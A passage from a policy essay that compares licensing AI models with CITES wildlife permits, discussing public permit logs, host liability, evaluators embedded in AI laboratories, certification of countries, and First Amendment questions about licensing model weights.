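| The same office handed over files with no ape permits in them | Who audits the issuer? | An outside body, using a public log that nobody can edit |
| Importing countries accepted implausible captive-bred claims | Do importers share liability? | A host answers for running an unlicensed model unless it made proper checks |
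| The breeder was the only witness to the hatching | Who can confirm where a model came from? | Independent evaluators who are present during training |

An AI permit office would face pressure even if nobody offered it a bribe, because governments want their own companies to succeed. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted its export control bureau. The department also reportedly waited months to restrict exports to Megaspeed, and acted on 23 November, after the affair had become public. The reports do not establish that anyone acted improperly. But other parts of the government seem to have wanted a say, since the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the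 November rule.

A public log of permits would make an issuer easier to audit. Web browsers already rely on similar logs. Companies that certify the identity of websites record their certificates there, so a site's owner can spot one it never requested. With a log like this, Guinea's officials could not have removed the ape permits from the files or backdated new ones. Outsiders could look for false statements without asking the issuer's permission, although the log would not expose them by itself.

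Shared liability has a partial precedent in the November rule, which requires data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. American export law also treats deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge, so a seller cannot escape liability by refusing to ask. The essay on digital minds goes further and suggests making developers insure themselves against penalties for mistreating a model, which would give insurers their own reasons to check developers' claims. But shared liability might lead cautious hosts to turn away small or unfamiliar customers, who could end up with hosts in countries with looser checks.

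#### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An evaluator inside an AI laboratory could watch a model's training from the start, whereas a customs officer first sees a parrot years after it hatched. Two companies have begun to let outside evaluators in. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, these organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but the company can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

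Unlike customs officers, people with this kind of access could compare a developer's training records with the computing power it used, deposit a dated fingerprint of the finished weights, and check that a model was running under the conditions in its licence. That would give a permit office evidence that did not come from the applicant, the kind CITES has most often lacked.

But these evaluators assess safety, not provenance or welfare, and they are there because the companies agreed to it. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners after a bad report, and the law would need to give evaluators under an AI permit the same protection. Someone other than the developer should also choose and pay them, given what allegedly happened at Colombia's caiman farms. METR's presence at both companies suggests that few organisations are qualified to do the work. Evaluators inside a few willing laboratories also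 could not see what happened to a copy after it left.

#### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries instead of companies or models. A country would qualify if its regulators met agreed minimum standards. Members would then refuse imports of goods made with AI in uncertified countries, and would restrict exports of AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to those countries. The proposal is modelled on the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering.

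CITES members accept a country's permits until they agree to suspend trade, which can take years. Certification would reverse this by requiring a country to show that its regulators are competent before it gets the benefits. Importing officials would have fewer doubtful permits to judge one by one, and a government might take the threat of losing access to chips more seriously than the threat of losing its tortoise exports.

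The United States already does something like this on its own. Under the November rule, it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. An international body would have more legitimacy but less freedom to act, because its members would argue over each other's status. Importers opposed suspending Cambodia's monkey exports because they wanted the monkeys, and some members would likewise defend a country that hosts valuable data centres.

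The certifying body would also have to check what regulators do, not only their laws. CITES grades its members' wildlife legislation, but a good grade doesn't stop an official from selling permits. And certification would give smugglers a reason to route chips through certified countries, as they have routed them through Singapore and Malaysia.

### Free speech and licences for weights

A US law requiring permission to publish weights could violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections anyway.

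The closest precedents come from the dispute over encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in his favour because the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no effective review by a court. The court later withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects program code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

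Weights fit that reasoning less well. A programmer can learn how code works by reading it, but nobody can learn much by reading 2 trillion numbers. Still, researchers study published weights with software, and sharing them is part of how they discuss their work. A court could reasonably rule either way.

If weights are speech, a licensing law would probably have to set clear standards and short deadlines, give applicants quick access to a judge, and require the government to justify a refusal. A security agency might be able to justify one by citing tests of a model's ability to break into computers. A welfare regulator would find this much harder, because no agreed test for sentience exists. A licence that depends on an official's hunch about consciousness is close to the unlimited discretion that the court rejected in Bernstein's case.

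Permits to run a model have a better chance of surviving, at least for large commercial operators. They would govern what a company does with its computers and leave people free to publish and study the weights. But for an open-weight model, the regulator would give up control over publication, the only point at which it could reach every copy, including those that later run on private machines.
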